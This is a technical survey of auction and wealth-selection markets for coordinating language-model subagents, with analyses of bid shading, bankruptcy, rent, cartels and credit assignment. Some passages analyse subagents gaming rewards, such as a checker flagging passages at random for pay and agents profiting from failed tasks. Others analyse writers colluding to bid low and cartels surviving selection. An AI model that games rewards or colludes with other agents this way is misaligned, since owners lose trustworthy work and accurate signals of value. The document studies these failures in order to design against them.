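The network failed when it had only one subagent for each language pair. Only one subagent translated out of Spanish, so it had no rival for Spanish text. Under the second-price rule it paid nothing, and the platform had to add 88 cents to each sale. Under the other two rules, the price fell to almost nothing.

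The French–Spanish translator earned nothing and could not cover its costs, so it then went bankrupt. The English–German translator failed in the same way, which left fewer buyers for English text. Buyers that had faced competition became sole buyers and cut their bids, until no route in the network could support itself.

The team then put several subagents on each language pair, whose costs varied by up to 50 per cent from a base figure. Competition kept bids up, value flowed back along the chain, and the market found the cheapest route from French to Korean, which went through Spanish and English and cost 4 cents. The market needed no subsidy under the first-price rule.

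Two rivals per pair were enough only for some bidding methods. The team compared four ways for a subagent to learn how far below its value to bid:

- Mirror descent lowers the bid a little after each win and raises it after each loss, while the subagent learns the value of the state separately.
- Thompson sampling draws a random bid around the subagent's best guess of what it needs to win. Even a perfect guess loses half the auctions.
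- A "Bayes-optimal" method picks the bid with the highest expected profit. It tends to bid below its guess and lose, which seems to confirm the guess, so it stops learning.
- PPO adjusts bids according to whether a deal earned more or less than the subagent's recent average.

With two rivals, only mirror descent and PPO kept the network running. With four, all the methods did.

#### Research and mathematics

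The team next used fixed language models as subagents and trained only the small bidding programs. Language models estimate their own chances of success poorly, so the team did not ask them for bids directly.

The main test, News Market, used 1,000 invented corporate controversies, so no model could answer from memory. Each controversy had one document in each of four collections: an encyclopedia, technical journals, news and social media. Answering a question took several searches, because facts from one document were needed to find the next. Two search subagents competed in each collection, one using narrow queries and the other broad ones. A sales subagent wrote the final answer and collected the reward.

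The team compared the market with a single agent that alternated between reasoning and searching, then repeated the comparison on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two of ten paragraphs. The market used the cheap model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, throughout. Costs are in US cents per task.

| System | News Market success | Cost | HotpotQA success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, same cheap model | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
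| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |
| Single agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |

On News Market, the mirror-descent market closed 82 per cent of the gap between the cheap model and the stronger one at about a tenth of the stronger model's cost. On HotpotQA, it did no better than the single cheap agent and cost eight times as much.

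With PPO, the market did worse than the single cheap agent on both tests. Suppose a subagent has earned 0.10 per sale on average, and stronger competition now forces it to bid higher. If it wins and gains 0.04, PPO pushes the bid back down because the gain is below average. PPO also pushes the bid down if it loses. Subagents therefore bid too little as the market matured. Their jobs on News Market also ended after 1.85 steps on average, compared with 3.12 under mirror descent. This fits the explanation, because low resale prices make further searching unprofitable.

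At every step, a central language model, the assessor, scored each subagent from 0 to 10 for how useful it would be next, and the bidding programs turned these scores into bids. On News Market, the assessor was instructed to give the sales subagent 0 or 1 until all the facts were in, and to score the holders of missing facts highly. Much of the planning was therefore central. The assessor accounted for nearly half the market's cost on News Market and about 94 per cent on HotpotQA. The published comparisons on these two tests lack a useful control, which would have run whichever subagent the assessor scored highest, without an auction.

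The test on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, is a better measure of what the auction adds, because the team also tried a conventional controller. Three subagents competed to write a solution, three to check it and three to revise it. At any point after the first solution, a submitter could win an auction and hand in the current answer, so work continued only if another subagent outbid the submitter.

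The auction got 74.8 per cent of problems right with an average of 0.28 revisions. A prompted language model that decided when to revise got 72.6 per cent with 0.24 revisions. Answering once without revision gave 69.2 per cent, and always revising twice gave 71.8 per cent. The auction's gain over the prompted model is small but statistically significant. The bidding programs used PPO on this task, though it had done badly on the others.

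Gemp and colleagues list several limits of the market. It needs enough competition at every step and relies on the central assessor. It handles one action at a time, so subagents cannot work in parallel, and each subagent considers only its current deal. The researchers left collusion and malicious bidding for future work.

### How much shading can cost

In a single auction, shading hurts the owner only when it changes the winner. If the best bidder values a task at 0.80 and bids 0.60, the owner loses nothing as long as everyone else bids less. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) examines how often shading makes the wrong bidder win. It measures the winning bidder's value as a share of the best bidder's value. The price of anarchy is the lowest share that strategic bidding can produce.

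Earlier work had shown that, at equilibrium, a first-price auction always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of the best possible value. If bidders' values are independent, the minimum rises to 1 − 1/e<sup>2</sup>, or 86.5 per cent. Trivedi and colleagues showed that this higher minimum holds approximately when values are nearly independent given a task that every bidder has seen. For example, a hard question lowers every model's chances of success, but the remaining differences between models may be largely unrelated.

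They also showed that close competition raises the minimum. Suppose the two strongest bidders always value the task at a fraction α or more of the average top value. The guaranteed share is then

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

With α at 0.5, this is about 82 per cent. The runner-up keeps the winning bid above the floor, so only the value above the floor is at risk.

If the floor sometimes fails, more rivals are needed to raise the guarantee. Suppose several bidders reach 90 per cent of the average top value only nine times in ten. The guarantee stays at 63 per cent with two such bidders, and rises to 74 per cent with four and 84 per cent with sixteen.

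The team tested these results on more than 30,000 prompts that 110 language models had already answered. They defined a model's value for a prompt as its estimated chance of a correct answer minus a cost based on its size, and calculated how strategic bidders would behave. With all 110 models bidding, the auction achieved 99.2 per cent of the best possible value. It achieved 98.8 per cent even with the worst near-equilibrium bids the team could find. Sending each type of prompt to the model that was best at it on average achieved 89.4 per cent, and using the single best model for every prompt achieved 78.1 per cent.

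Results in small markets depended much more on which models took part. A market of four similar models lost 0.4 per cent of the possible value in the worst case. One with a strong general model and three weaker ones lost 5.1 per cent, and bids there were far lower, with the winner bidding on average 29 per cent below its own valuation. When the team replaced one weak model with a second strong one, the loss fell to 0.8 per cent.

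These figures are for single auctions. In a resale chain, shading does harm even when the right subagent wins, because the seller gets less than its work is worth. Four similar models shaded by about 12 per cent. If every buyer in a chain of five sales did the same, and the work cost nothing, only 52 per cent of the final reward would reach the first seller. At 29 per cent shading, only 18 per cent would. This works like a heavy discount on later rewards, so the market will favour short routes over better long ones.

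One remedy that Trivedi and colleagues propose is for the platform to enter its own model and publicly bid that model's true value, which acts as a reserve price. In the research assistant, suppose the owner adds a reserve writer worth 0.75. Writer A, which now has no other rivals, has to bid just over 0.75. The search subagent then expects about 0.70 after costs and outbids the memory subagent. This only works if the owner already knows what the reserve writer is worth at that step, which is the kind of central knowledge that the market should make unnecessary.

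### Hypotheses that bid for a decision

Bidders do not have to be strategic for an auction to expose their value. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, designed an auction for an agent that faces a series of decisions and cannot work out the best answer to each. The bidders are hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward between 0 and 1. Each decision goes as follows:

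1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
2. The highest bidder decides what the agent does.
3. It pays its bid and receives the reward that the decision actually brings.
4. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time.

Suppose a hypothesis starts with 2 credits and always promises 0.9, but its advice earns only 0.5. It loses 0.4 each time it wins, so after three wins it has 0.8 and can bid no more than that. The fourth win leaves it with 0.5, so it can no longer bid more than its advice earns, and a rival that truthfully promises 0.6 will beat it from then on.

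The allowances let the agent test a discredited hypothesis again, in case it has improved. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the average per decision falls towards zero. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, all the allowances together come to about 12 credits after 1,000 decisions and 24 after a million. A hypothesis can only overpromise with credit it has, so these totals also limit how far the agent's expectations can exceed its rewards. After 1,000 decisions, the average excess is at most about 0.012 per decision, and this limit keeps shrinking.

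They proved that such an agent eventually earns at least as much on average as any option whose payoff a hypothesis can reliably guarantee. It also learns to value unpredictable options correctly. For example, if an option pays 1 or 0 depending on a distant binary digit of π that nobody can predict in the available time, the agent learns to value it at 0.5 and prefers a certain 0.6.

Competition comes from the range of hypotheses. For an option worth 0.5, one hypothesis may promise 0.45, another 0.49 and another 0.499, and the higher promises win and still make money. These near-copies play the same role as the clones in Chang and colleagues' theorem, without any reasoning about rivals.

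Paying for promises also avoids a weakness of decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of each possible action. According to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), self-interested experts can manipulate the outcome if the decision-maker always picks the action with the best forecast. The usual remedy is to choose some actions at random, including ones with worse forecasts.

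The main limit of the hypothesis auction is that it treats each decision separately. Suppose one option yields 0.6 now and leaves only 0.1 for the next decision, while another yields 0.3 now and makes 0.9 possible at the next. The auction will choose the first, although its total is 0.7 and the second's is 1.2. In a resale chain, a subagent that chose the second option could sell the better position to the next bidder, but resale brings back the problem of a buyer with no rival.

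### Which assumptions fail first

Competition is likely to be the first condition to fail, because a chain needs it at every step. A system with fifty subagents may still have only one that can read a particular database. Losing exact clones is a minor problem by comparison, because close rivals still pass on most of the value.

An owner can create competition by copying subagents, but selecting them by profit works against it. A subagent and its clone both make no profit, so an owner that deletes unprofitable subagents may delete one of them. The survivor then has no rival and makes a large profit on every sale, while the subagents that supply it go bankrupt. In the economy that Qi and colleagues built, bankruptcy pushes surviving bids towards the value of the best available subagent, but only if rivals can outbid a subagent that bids too low.

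The assumption that subagents consider only the current deal is easy to enforce in a simple bidding program but harder to enforce with a language model that remembers past auctions. Suppose two identical writers each value a state at 0.80. If they compete, each earns nothing. If they take turns bidding 0.01 while the other stays out, each earns 0.79 on every second sale, and the search subagent gets almost nothing. A writer has reason to stay out only if it expects to meet the other again.

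Like Baum's argument, all these results take the outside reward as given. If the evaluator pays 1 credit for any answer with a citation, right or wrong, writer A is worth 0.90 credits after costs and writer B is worth 0.95. Writer B will win even if every other assumption holds, and the owner will get correct answers 75 per cent of the time instead of 90.

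## Wealth as the test of survival: bankruptcy, rent and copying

The subagents that Chang and colleagues trained could change their bids, but nobody added or removed any. An owner can instead leave each subagent unchanged, delete those that run out of credit and copy those that grow rich. The Hayek machine did this with small programs, and *Economy of Minds* does it with prompted language models.

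Such a market needs rules beyond those of the auction. Each new subagent gets starting wealth, which determines how many losses it can take. Every subagent pays rent at regular intervals, whether or not it has worked. If a subagent's balance falls below zero, it is bankrupt and the program removes it. The program then replaces the removed subagents with copies of rich ones that have small changes, called mutations, and with corrected versions of poor ones.

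Bad luck matters more when it gets a subagent deleted than when it makes the subagent lose an auction, because the loser of an auction can win the next one. Suppose a checker in the research assistant pays 10 credits each time it acts. One time in five it catches a mistake and earns 60 credits, and otherwise it earns nothing. It gains 2 credits per turn on average, so the owner should keep it. But if it starts with 50 credits, it has a 63 per cent chance of eventually going bankrupt, even without rent. With 200 credits the chance is 20 per cent, and with 500 it is 2 per cent. More starting wealth also lets bad subagents last longer. A checker that never finds anything can act 21 times before it goes bankrupt if it starts with 200 credits, and 51 times if it starts with 500.

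Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how well wealth identifies the best participant. Three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet repeatedly on a hidden state of the world, and the winners shared the pool in proportion to their bets. Each copy received a signal about the state, and the three signals were wrong 0, 10 and 25 per cent of the time. In at least four of five runs of 40 rounds, the best-informed agent ended with nearly all the money. In another market, two agents with identical signals ended with unequal wealth. This was a small betting market with no auction for the right to act, but it suggests that wealth can identify an agent that is clearly the best and still mislead an owner choosing between near-equals.

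### One cycle in Economy of Minds

In the economy that Qi and colleagues built, all subagents use the same language model and differ only in their prompts, bids and balances. Suppose the research assistant has a search subagent that bids 20 and an old drafter that bids 40. A new drafter, a mutated copy of a rich subagent, has just joined. Each has 100 credits, and a correct report earns 60. One cycle goes as follows:

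1. Each subagent's model reads the state of the job and decides whether its wake-up condition applies. Only the search subagent wakes. It pays its bid of 20 to the house, which takes the credits out of circulation, and collects sources.
2. Both drafters now wake. The new one has never bid before, so the program sets its bid just above the highest bid among its rivals, at 41, and freezes it.
3. The new drafter wins and pays 41 to the search subagent.
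4. It finishes the report and receives the 60, because the outside reward goes to the last subagent to act.
5. Every subagent pays rent, here 2 credits.
6. The program removes any subagent whose balance is below zero and writes prompts for new ones.

| Subagent | Before | Pays | Receives | Rent | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 100 | 20 | 41 | 2 | 119 |
| Old drafter | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98 |
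| New drafter | 100 | 41 | 60 | 2 | 117 |

If the new drafter keeps succeeding, the old one never wins again and rent bankrupts it about fifty tasks later. If the new drafter's reports fail, it loses 43 credits a task and goes bankrupt on the third, and the old drafter takes over again.

When a subagent goes bankrupt during a training task, the program removes it, restores the other subagents' balances to what they were before the task, and runs the task again. It repeats this until no subagent goes bankrupt or it reaches a limit. For each bankrupt subagent, the program may add a mutated copy of the richest subagent or a version of the bankrupt one with its prompt rewritten to correct what went wrong. It also adds subagents at regular intervals, and if the population becomes too small, it makes variations of the original prompts.

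The published procedure gives newcomers their starting wealth without charging the parent. In the Hayek machine, money from outside made selling to reckless newcomers more profitable than cooperating. The bidding rule limits that danger because the new drafter pays only 1 credit more than the old one would have, so the search subagent gains little from selling to it.

The same rule works badly when a newcomer has no rival, because the newcomer bids just above zero and the subagent before it earns almost nothing until a competitor arrives. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids, giving every subagent the same bid, and setting bids in proportion to wealth, as Holland did. The frozen bids worked best, which they link to Baum's finding that adaptive bids can cause bubbles.

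Rent is hardest on subagents that are rarely needed. If rent is 2 credits a task, a subagent that reads Portuguese contracts and gets work once in fifty tasks must make a profit of 100 credits each time to cover this, which is impossible if a correct report earns 60. Its bankruptcy is the right outcome if keeping it costs 2 credits a task. Keeping it does cost something, since its model checks the wake-up condition at every step, but an owner who sets the rent above this cost will lose useful specialists.

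### Where the surviving bids settle

Qi and colleagues proved a theorem about what this selection does to bids in the long run. Let V be the average income, including the resale price, that the best possible specialist would earn by acting in a given situation. Let β be the highest bid among the subagents that keep winning there and never go bankrupt, and let ε be the largest amount by which a newcomer can outbid its rivals. Then, with probability 1,

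V − ε ≤ β ≤ V

A subagent that bids more than it earns loses money on average and eventually goes bankrupt, however large its balance, which sets an upper limit on surviving bids. If the surviving bids are too low, a good newcomer can outbid them and still make a profit. Early bad luck may bankrupt it, but it has some chance of surviving for good, and with an endless supply of such newcomers one eventually will. A surviving subagent earns at least its bid, so the highest-bidding survivor must be within ε of the best specialist.

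The theorem assumes that the same situation recurs. In a task with hidden information, the situation includes everything that has happened so far, so the research assistant will never see the same text twice. In practice a subagent makes the same bid in a range of similar situations, and that bid reflects its average income across them.

Suppose a drafter bids 58 on every job. It earns 90 on easy jobs and 30 on hard ones, and half the jobs are easy, so its average profit is 2 credits a job. A specialist that could earn 45 on each hard job would have to bid 59 to win it. It would lose 14 each time and go bankrupt, even though the system would gain 15 on every hard job by using it. The surviving bid for hard jobs is 58, more than the 45 the best specialist could earn, so the upper limit does not hold. The proof does not cover this case because it includes only the income from one situation.

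Competition can correct the mistake in stages. A specialist in easy jobs can enter at 59 and earn 90. The old drafter then wins only hard jobs, loses 28 on each and goes bankrupt, which lets the specialist in hard jobs enter. Overgeneral rules cause the same problem in classifier systems, and XCS dealt with it by breeding rules for accuracy.

The theorem also assumes that incomes do not change over time. But a subagent's income comes mostly from the next subagent's bid, and that subagent may be replaced. The outside reward can change too. In the team's accelerator-design task, subagents search for efficient ways to run a neural network on a chip, and only a new record earns a reward. Each record makes the next one harder to set, so a subagent that was worth its bid early may not be worth it later.

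Finally, the theorem assumes that whenever bids are too low, a nearly perfect newcomer has some chance of appearing. Producing such a newcomer is the hardest part of the problem. In Kwee and colleagues' version of the Hayek machine, mutation never produced the subagents that a general solution needed. A language model that reads the record of a failure and rewrites the prompt is probably a much better source of newcomers than random mutation. But Qi and colleagues list as a limitation that only prompts can change. A specialist can therefore be no better than the best prompt can make the underlying model.

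### Selected, but not optimising

Frozen bids also adjust slowly, because they change only through selection among the subagents and no subagent optimises anything. Subagents that learn their bids, as in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, can bid differently on easy and hard jobs and correct a bid that turns out wrong.

Suppose a drafter that earns 80 credits per job bids 79 for the search subagent's sources and has saved 1,000. If its income falls to 50 per job, it loses 29 on each one and wins 35 more jobs before it goes bankrupt. A richer drafter would last longer, so past success delays the correction. If its income rises to 120 instead, its bid stays at 79. If each newcomer bids 1 credit above the current price, forty would have to enter one after another to bring the price to 119. Until then, the search subagent receives too little for its sources.

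The theorem describes what happens over unlimited time, but Qi and colleagues trained on only 100 mathematics problems, 30 finance questions and 40 scientific ones. Without rent, a newcomer that starts with 100 credits and bids 1 credit more than it earns from each win goes bankrupt after about 100 wins, which is longer than most of these runs. The theorem shows where the bids would eventually settle, but it can't explain much of what happened in the experiments.

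The paper's other theorems assume that prices are good. If every auction winner is within 2 credits of the best choice, a ten-step job loses at most 20 credits. If bids also become more and more accurate at every point of every job, the average loss compared with a perfect coordinator falls to zero. A single fixed bid per subagent will not usually meet that condition.

Another theorem covers jobs made of subtasks with a fixed order of dependence. If the next bid reflects the value of the work still possible, each subagent's payment matches what its step added when it acted, apart from a baseline amount. The paper calls this "Shapley-like", but the payment reflects only the one order in which the subagents happened to act. In the earlier example, whichever of the two identical checkers acts first would be credited with 40 and the other with nothing, instead of 20 each. If the same checker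 usually acts first, rent will remove the other, leaving the system without a spare.

### Means, best runs and missing parts

Qi and colleagues used two benchmarks to test which parts of the economy matter. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they limited each subagent to short outputs so that none could solve a whole problem alone. On Finance-Agent-Bench, a set of questions about company filings, they gave each subagent only one of four tools. The comparison on each benchmark was a complete agent that used the same model without these restrictions. Its MATH score is a published figure for the model, Llama 3.1 8B.

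| Benchmark | System | Mean (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Complete agent | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| MATH | Full economy | 43.9 | 57.0 |
| MATH | Rent ten times higher | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| MATH | Reward cut to a fifth | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| MATH | Reward four times higher | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| Finance | Complete agent | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Finance | Full economy | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Finance | No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
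| Finance | No exploration | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| Finance | No exploitation | 33.5 | 60.0 |

The paper's headline rise on MATH, from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent, matches the best run. On average, the economy scored 8 points below the complete agent. In the scientific-research test, the mean and best figures cover checkpoints during training, so the mean includes populations that had barely started to learn. If the MATH mean also covers checkpoints, it understates what a fully trained population can do, but the best result still overstates it.

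In the finance test, exploration means amending failed subagents, and exploitation means copying successful ones. Removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points, which is less than one of the 20 test questions. Removing exploration lowered it by 26.5 points, or more than five questions. An economy that could only copy its successful subagents therefore scored below the untrained population's 45.0. Most of the gain seems to come from rewriting the prompts of failed subagents. Wealth determines which prompts to rewrite, but the experiment does not show that it works better than a simple record of which subagents took part in failed tasks.

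Results on the other tasks were also uneven. In scientific research, the economy averaged 8.5 per cent, with a best of 20.0 per cent. GEA, a method in which complete agents improve by sharing experience, averaged 1.8 per cent, with a best of 5.0 per cent. In accelerator design, the economy reduced the average energy-delay product, a combined measure of energy use and running time, to 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a complete agent using the same model and 80.2 for a specialised search method.

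### What copying does to the prompts

The scientific-research run shows a lineage most clearly. It succeeded on 11 of its 40 tasks, and descendants of one executor, the subagent that carries out the reasoning, took part in nine of those successes. The executor's original prompt had four general instructions, such as to track signs and units. After five generations it had eight specific checks, including counting the equations against the unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations. These checks helped the executor with questions in subjects it had not been trained on, such as a spectroscopy question that came after physics and pharmacology. Qi and colleagues do not claim that any particular line of the prompt caused a particular answer.

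The order of work changed too. An early physics problem took ten steps and involved all five roles, with a verifier checking the executor's work three times. A later protein problem took three steps and earned full marks. The population still included verifiers, but they stayed inactive because their wake-up checks had classed them as not needed.

The market pays for a verifier only when the verifier's work raises a later bid or the outside reward. Going without a verifier saves money if the executor's own checks are good enough, but an owner who wants a second opinion will have to require one.

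### A generalist among specialists

In a test on the finance benchmark, Qi and colleagues added a generalist subagent with all four tools, and it did not take over the economy. It had a few offspring around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, but these soon disappeared, and a single generalist remained to the end. The specialists in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight subagents each.

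The team attributes this to the useful lessons a narrow job produces. The filings specialist kept making the same few mistakes, such as confusing a division's figures with the company total, and its prompt gained a precise rule against each. The generalist's prompt collected broad advice, such as comparing sources and checking the size of a result. The specialist was therefore often the better choice for the task being auctioned.

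The frozen bid is another possible explanation. The generalist has one bid for searching, reading and answering, so it will bid too much for some steps and too little for others, whatever its prompt contains. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the previous one. It also used the same language model for every agent, so it doesn't show how a generalist running on a much stronger model would do. And it measured the number of subagents, which is a limited guide to power because most of the credit can still pass through a single subagent.

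### Freezing the population before use

Before testing, the team freezes the trained population and gives each test question its own copy. The subagents still wake and bid, but no credit is transferred.

With the bids frozen, the economy becomes a list of prompts in order of priority. At each step, the highest-ranked prompt whose wake-up condition is met acts. An owner can read the list, test it and run the same version again later. In the scientific-research run, the list would have had between 10 and 17 entries on the successful tasks.

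Freezing also spares users the poor results that exploration can produce. A newcomer always wins the first auction it enters, so a live economy, like the Hayek machine during training, regularly gives work to untested subagents. But a frozen population cannot adapt, so the owner has to go back to training when the work changes. The published scores are for a fixed checkpoint and give no evidence about an economy that keeps trading and breeding for months while people use it.

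### When the cartel is the survivor

Qi and colleagues also proved that a subagent will eventually go bankrupt if it overbids by at least some fixed amount in every recurring situation. They call such a subagent malicious, but the result only covers subagents that lose money, so a harmful subagent that makes a profit will not go bankrupt.

A cartel is harder to remove than a single agent because payments between its members cancel out. Its wealth rises with the outside rewards its members collect and the payments they receive from non-members, and falls with what they pay to non-members and to the house.

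Suppose two subagents, P and Q, work together. P buys a half-finished report from an outsider for 40 and sells it to Q for 70, and Q finishes it for a reward of 60. P gains 30 per report and Q loses 10. Judged alone, Q should go bankrupt. But the pair gains 20, and if P can pass enough of its profit back, Q survives. If the outsider's price rises to 65, the pair loses 5 per report and will run out of money however it shares its funds.

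The formal result is that a cartel disappears if every group of its members that could survive loses money overall in its dealings with everyone else. Otherwise, in the paper's words, it "may persist or even form a monopoly". Selection then acts on the cartel as a unit, and the owner can no longer judge a member's value by its balance.

Frozen bids make some forms of collusion harder, because two writers cannot take turns bidding low if neither can change its bid. Newcomers also make collusion harder, since one that can finish the report for 60 may enter at 41, just above P, and take the profit. But a language model still decides whether a subagent wakes, so two subagents could take turns by staying asleep. The paper reports no experiment on collusion, and its proofs do not show how quickly a newcomer would break up a cartel.

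### Removing the poorest in Diagon

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, tried wealth-based selection in Diagon, an economy closer to a market with many owners because its 25 agents all work for their own profit. The agents came from five families of language models and had five kinds of skill. Each started with 1 dollar and received two tasks a round, which it had to hire another agent to do. After seeing the work, the hiring agent paid between 50 and 100 per cent of the agreed price.

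Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. The copy had its parent's model and skills, but no reputation. It received the removed agent's remaining money, so replacement did not change the total amount of money.

After 24 rounds the trading agents had an average of 166.00 dollars, compared with 50.50 for agents that did all their own tasks. Their average quality score was 0.545, compared with 0.459 for the agents working alone. Both groups had the same schedule of removal and copying, so the comparison doesn't show whether selection helped.

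The payment rules may explain much of why wealth more than tripled while the share of successful tasks rose only from 49.7 to 59.3 per cent. An agent that posted a task received the full reward however bad the work was, while an agent working alone received the reward multiplied by its quality score. In the trading market, the contractor's price cancels out between the two parties, so their combined profit is the reward minus the cost of doing and arranging the work. A failed task therefore added as much to the agents' combined wealth as a successful one.

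The surplus also depended on the team multiplying each task's reward and cost by ten, to imitate large jobs in which bidding and judging cost little compared with the work itself. Without that multiplier, the surplus from a task no longer covered those costs, and agents went bankrupt.

Liu and colleagues varied the strength of selection in one run, replacing three agents every three rounds instead of one every six. Every measure they tested got worse, probably because reputations took 15 to 20 rounds to settle. The market was removing agents before anyone could tell the bad from the unlucky, and replacing them with agents nobody had reason to trust.

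In longer runs of 48 rounds, at the original pace of one replacement every six rounds, disputes over payment increased after round 24. The team attributes this to selection making the population more uniform. But the market had replaced at most eight of its 25 agents by the end, so there may be other causes.

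## Gaining resources without adding value

Agents in Diagon could gain wealth even when their tasks failed. Most cases of agents gaining resources without adding value are harder to spot, so an owner needs a test for whether a payment gives a subagent the right incentive. Wolpert and Tumer, of NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed one. In *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (1999), they asked what each learning agent in a large system should receive so that the whole system does well.

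### When a private payoff follows the system's payoff

A payment is *factored* if, whenever one subagent changes its action and the others keep theirs fixed, that subagent's private payoff rises exactly when the system's payoff rises.

Suppose the research assistant pays its checker 2 credits for every passage it flags as wrong. The checker has four choices:

| Checker's choice | System's payoff | Difference payoff | Income from flags |
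|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully, flags 3 errors | 100 | 8 | 6 |
| Checks quickly, flags 2 errors | 97 | 5 | 4 |
| Does nothing | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags 6 passages at random | 90 | −2 | 12 |

The income from flags is not factored, because the choice that pays the checker most is the worst one for the owner. The difference payoff, which Wolpert and Tumer recommended, ranks the four choices correctly. It is

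D = G − G<sub>0</sub>

where G is the system's payoff and G<sub>0</sub> is what the payoff would have been if the subagent had done nothing, here 92. The subagent cannot change G<sub>0</sub>, so anything that raises D raises G by the same amount. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares D to the change in the system's payoff if the agent "had never existed", and calls it the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would be like without him.

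D is the subagent's contribution, so income minus D is its capture. The random flagger earns 12 and contributes −2, so its capture is 14. Capture distorts behaviour when a subagent can increase it by its own actions, as the random flagger does. A fixed allowance of 5 credits a job on top of D would not change the checker's behaviour, because all four choices would pay 5 more and careful checking would still pay best. The allowance would only make the checker look richer than it should when the owner decides which subagents to copy.

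Paying every subagent the system's whole payoff is also factored, but the payment is noisy. Suppose the checker's choice changes the payoff by 2, while the other subagents and luck typically move it by 30. The checker would need to try each choice about 1,800 times before the difference was twice the typical error in measuring it. If subtracting G<sub>0</sub> cuts the random variation from 30 to 3, it needs only 18 tries of each. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* gives this as the reason for preferring the difference payoff, since the subtraction removes much of the noise from other agents and leaves the incentive unchanged. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* adds that, in general, no payment scheme can be both factored and free of this noise for every agent.

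### Replaying a job without one subagent

G<sub>0</sub> is the result the system would have reached without the subagent, so the owner can't observe it directly. To find it, the owner has to return the system to the moment before the subagent acted and run the rest of the job without the subagent, repeating this for each one. Chance makes this harder, because the second run may turn out differently for reasons unrelated to the missing subagent.

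*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) introduces a simulator that avoids both problems. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire on a grid, and each has 20 possible actions at every step. The simulator can save any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and replay it without one agent's firefighting, using the same random draws for the fire's spread.

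Moghaddasi trained agents with the same learning method under several reward schemes. The burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, was 26.6 per cent when all the agents shared one reward and 20.9 per cent with difference payoffs calculated by replaying a single step. Another scheme, which requires no replay, rewarded each agent for every cell it treated on or beside the fire. It did worse than the difference payoff in all eight pairs of runs.

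The usual way to avoid replays is to train a neural network, called a critic, to predict the team's result after each action an agent could take. The agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus the average prediction over all its actions, which is similar to the difference payoff. In Moghaddasi's test, agents trained on this credit did no better than agents that shared one reward. The critics predicted the team's results well, but the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Credit is a small difference between large numbers, so a small error in a prediction can be a large error in the credit. If one action leads to a total of 1,000 and another to 998, a 1 per cent error in one prediction is about 10, which is five times the difference between the actions.

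Moghaddasi replayed every action 256 times for one critic, and the results were still too noisy to rank an agent's actions reliably.

Systems of language models are easier to replay in one respect, because the text written so far largely determines what happens next. An owner can restore that text and continue without one subagent's message. Moghaddasi cites several recent methods that do this. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that subtracting the result without an agent from the result with it does not bias that agent's learning, and gives a condition under which this makes learning less noisy than a shared reward does. But an owner cannot take back an email to a client, and a web page may change before the second run.

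Even a perfect replay is misleading when a job needs several subagents at once. If a task succeeds only with three searchers and the system has one, removing that one changes nothing. Its difference payoff is 0, the same as for doing nothing, so it has no reason to start. D++ adds imaginary copies of the subagent and measures how much the result would improve, which rewards the subagent for a step that would be useful with more help.

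### Sharing out the whole reward

Often the owner sees only the total result. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Bengt Holmstrom (1982) studied this problem in a team whose members choose how hard to work and share the output. He showed that no rule that always divides the whole output among them gives all of them the right incentive.

Suppose four workers split their output equally, and one unit of effort costs a worker 1 and adds 3 to the output. The worker would receive a quarter of the 3, or 0.75, which would leave it 0.25 worse off, so it makes no effort. All four face the same choice, and together they give up a net gain of 8.

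An unequal or more complicated split does not help. The output is 12 if all four work and 9 if one stops. Nobody can tell who stopped, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by at least 1 when the output falls to 9. Those cuts add up to at least 4, but the output has fallen by only 3.

With three workers, the cuts would total exactly 3, and an equal split would just be enough. This no longer works when workers can vary their effort by small amounts. At the best level of effort, the last bit of work takes effort worth almost exactly what it adds to output, so a worker who slacks enough to lower output by a small amount e saves effort worth about e. To deter every worker, the rule must cut each one's pay by about e, or n × e in total for a team of n, but output has fallen by only e. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) gives the full proof, which also covers rules where pay jumps at certain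 levels of output.

The theorem no longer applies if some of the output can go to someone outside the team. Suppose an owner pays each of the four workers 2 if the output reaches 12, and nothing otherwise. A worker who stops saves 1 and loses 2, so all four work and the owner keeps 4. If the output is 9, the owner keeps all of it. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who do not do the work. Under this scheme, though, the team can get stuck at zero output, because one person working alone cannot reach the target. One piece of bad luck also leaves everyone unpaid.

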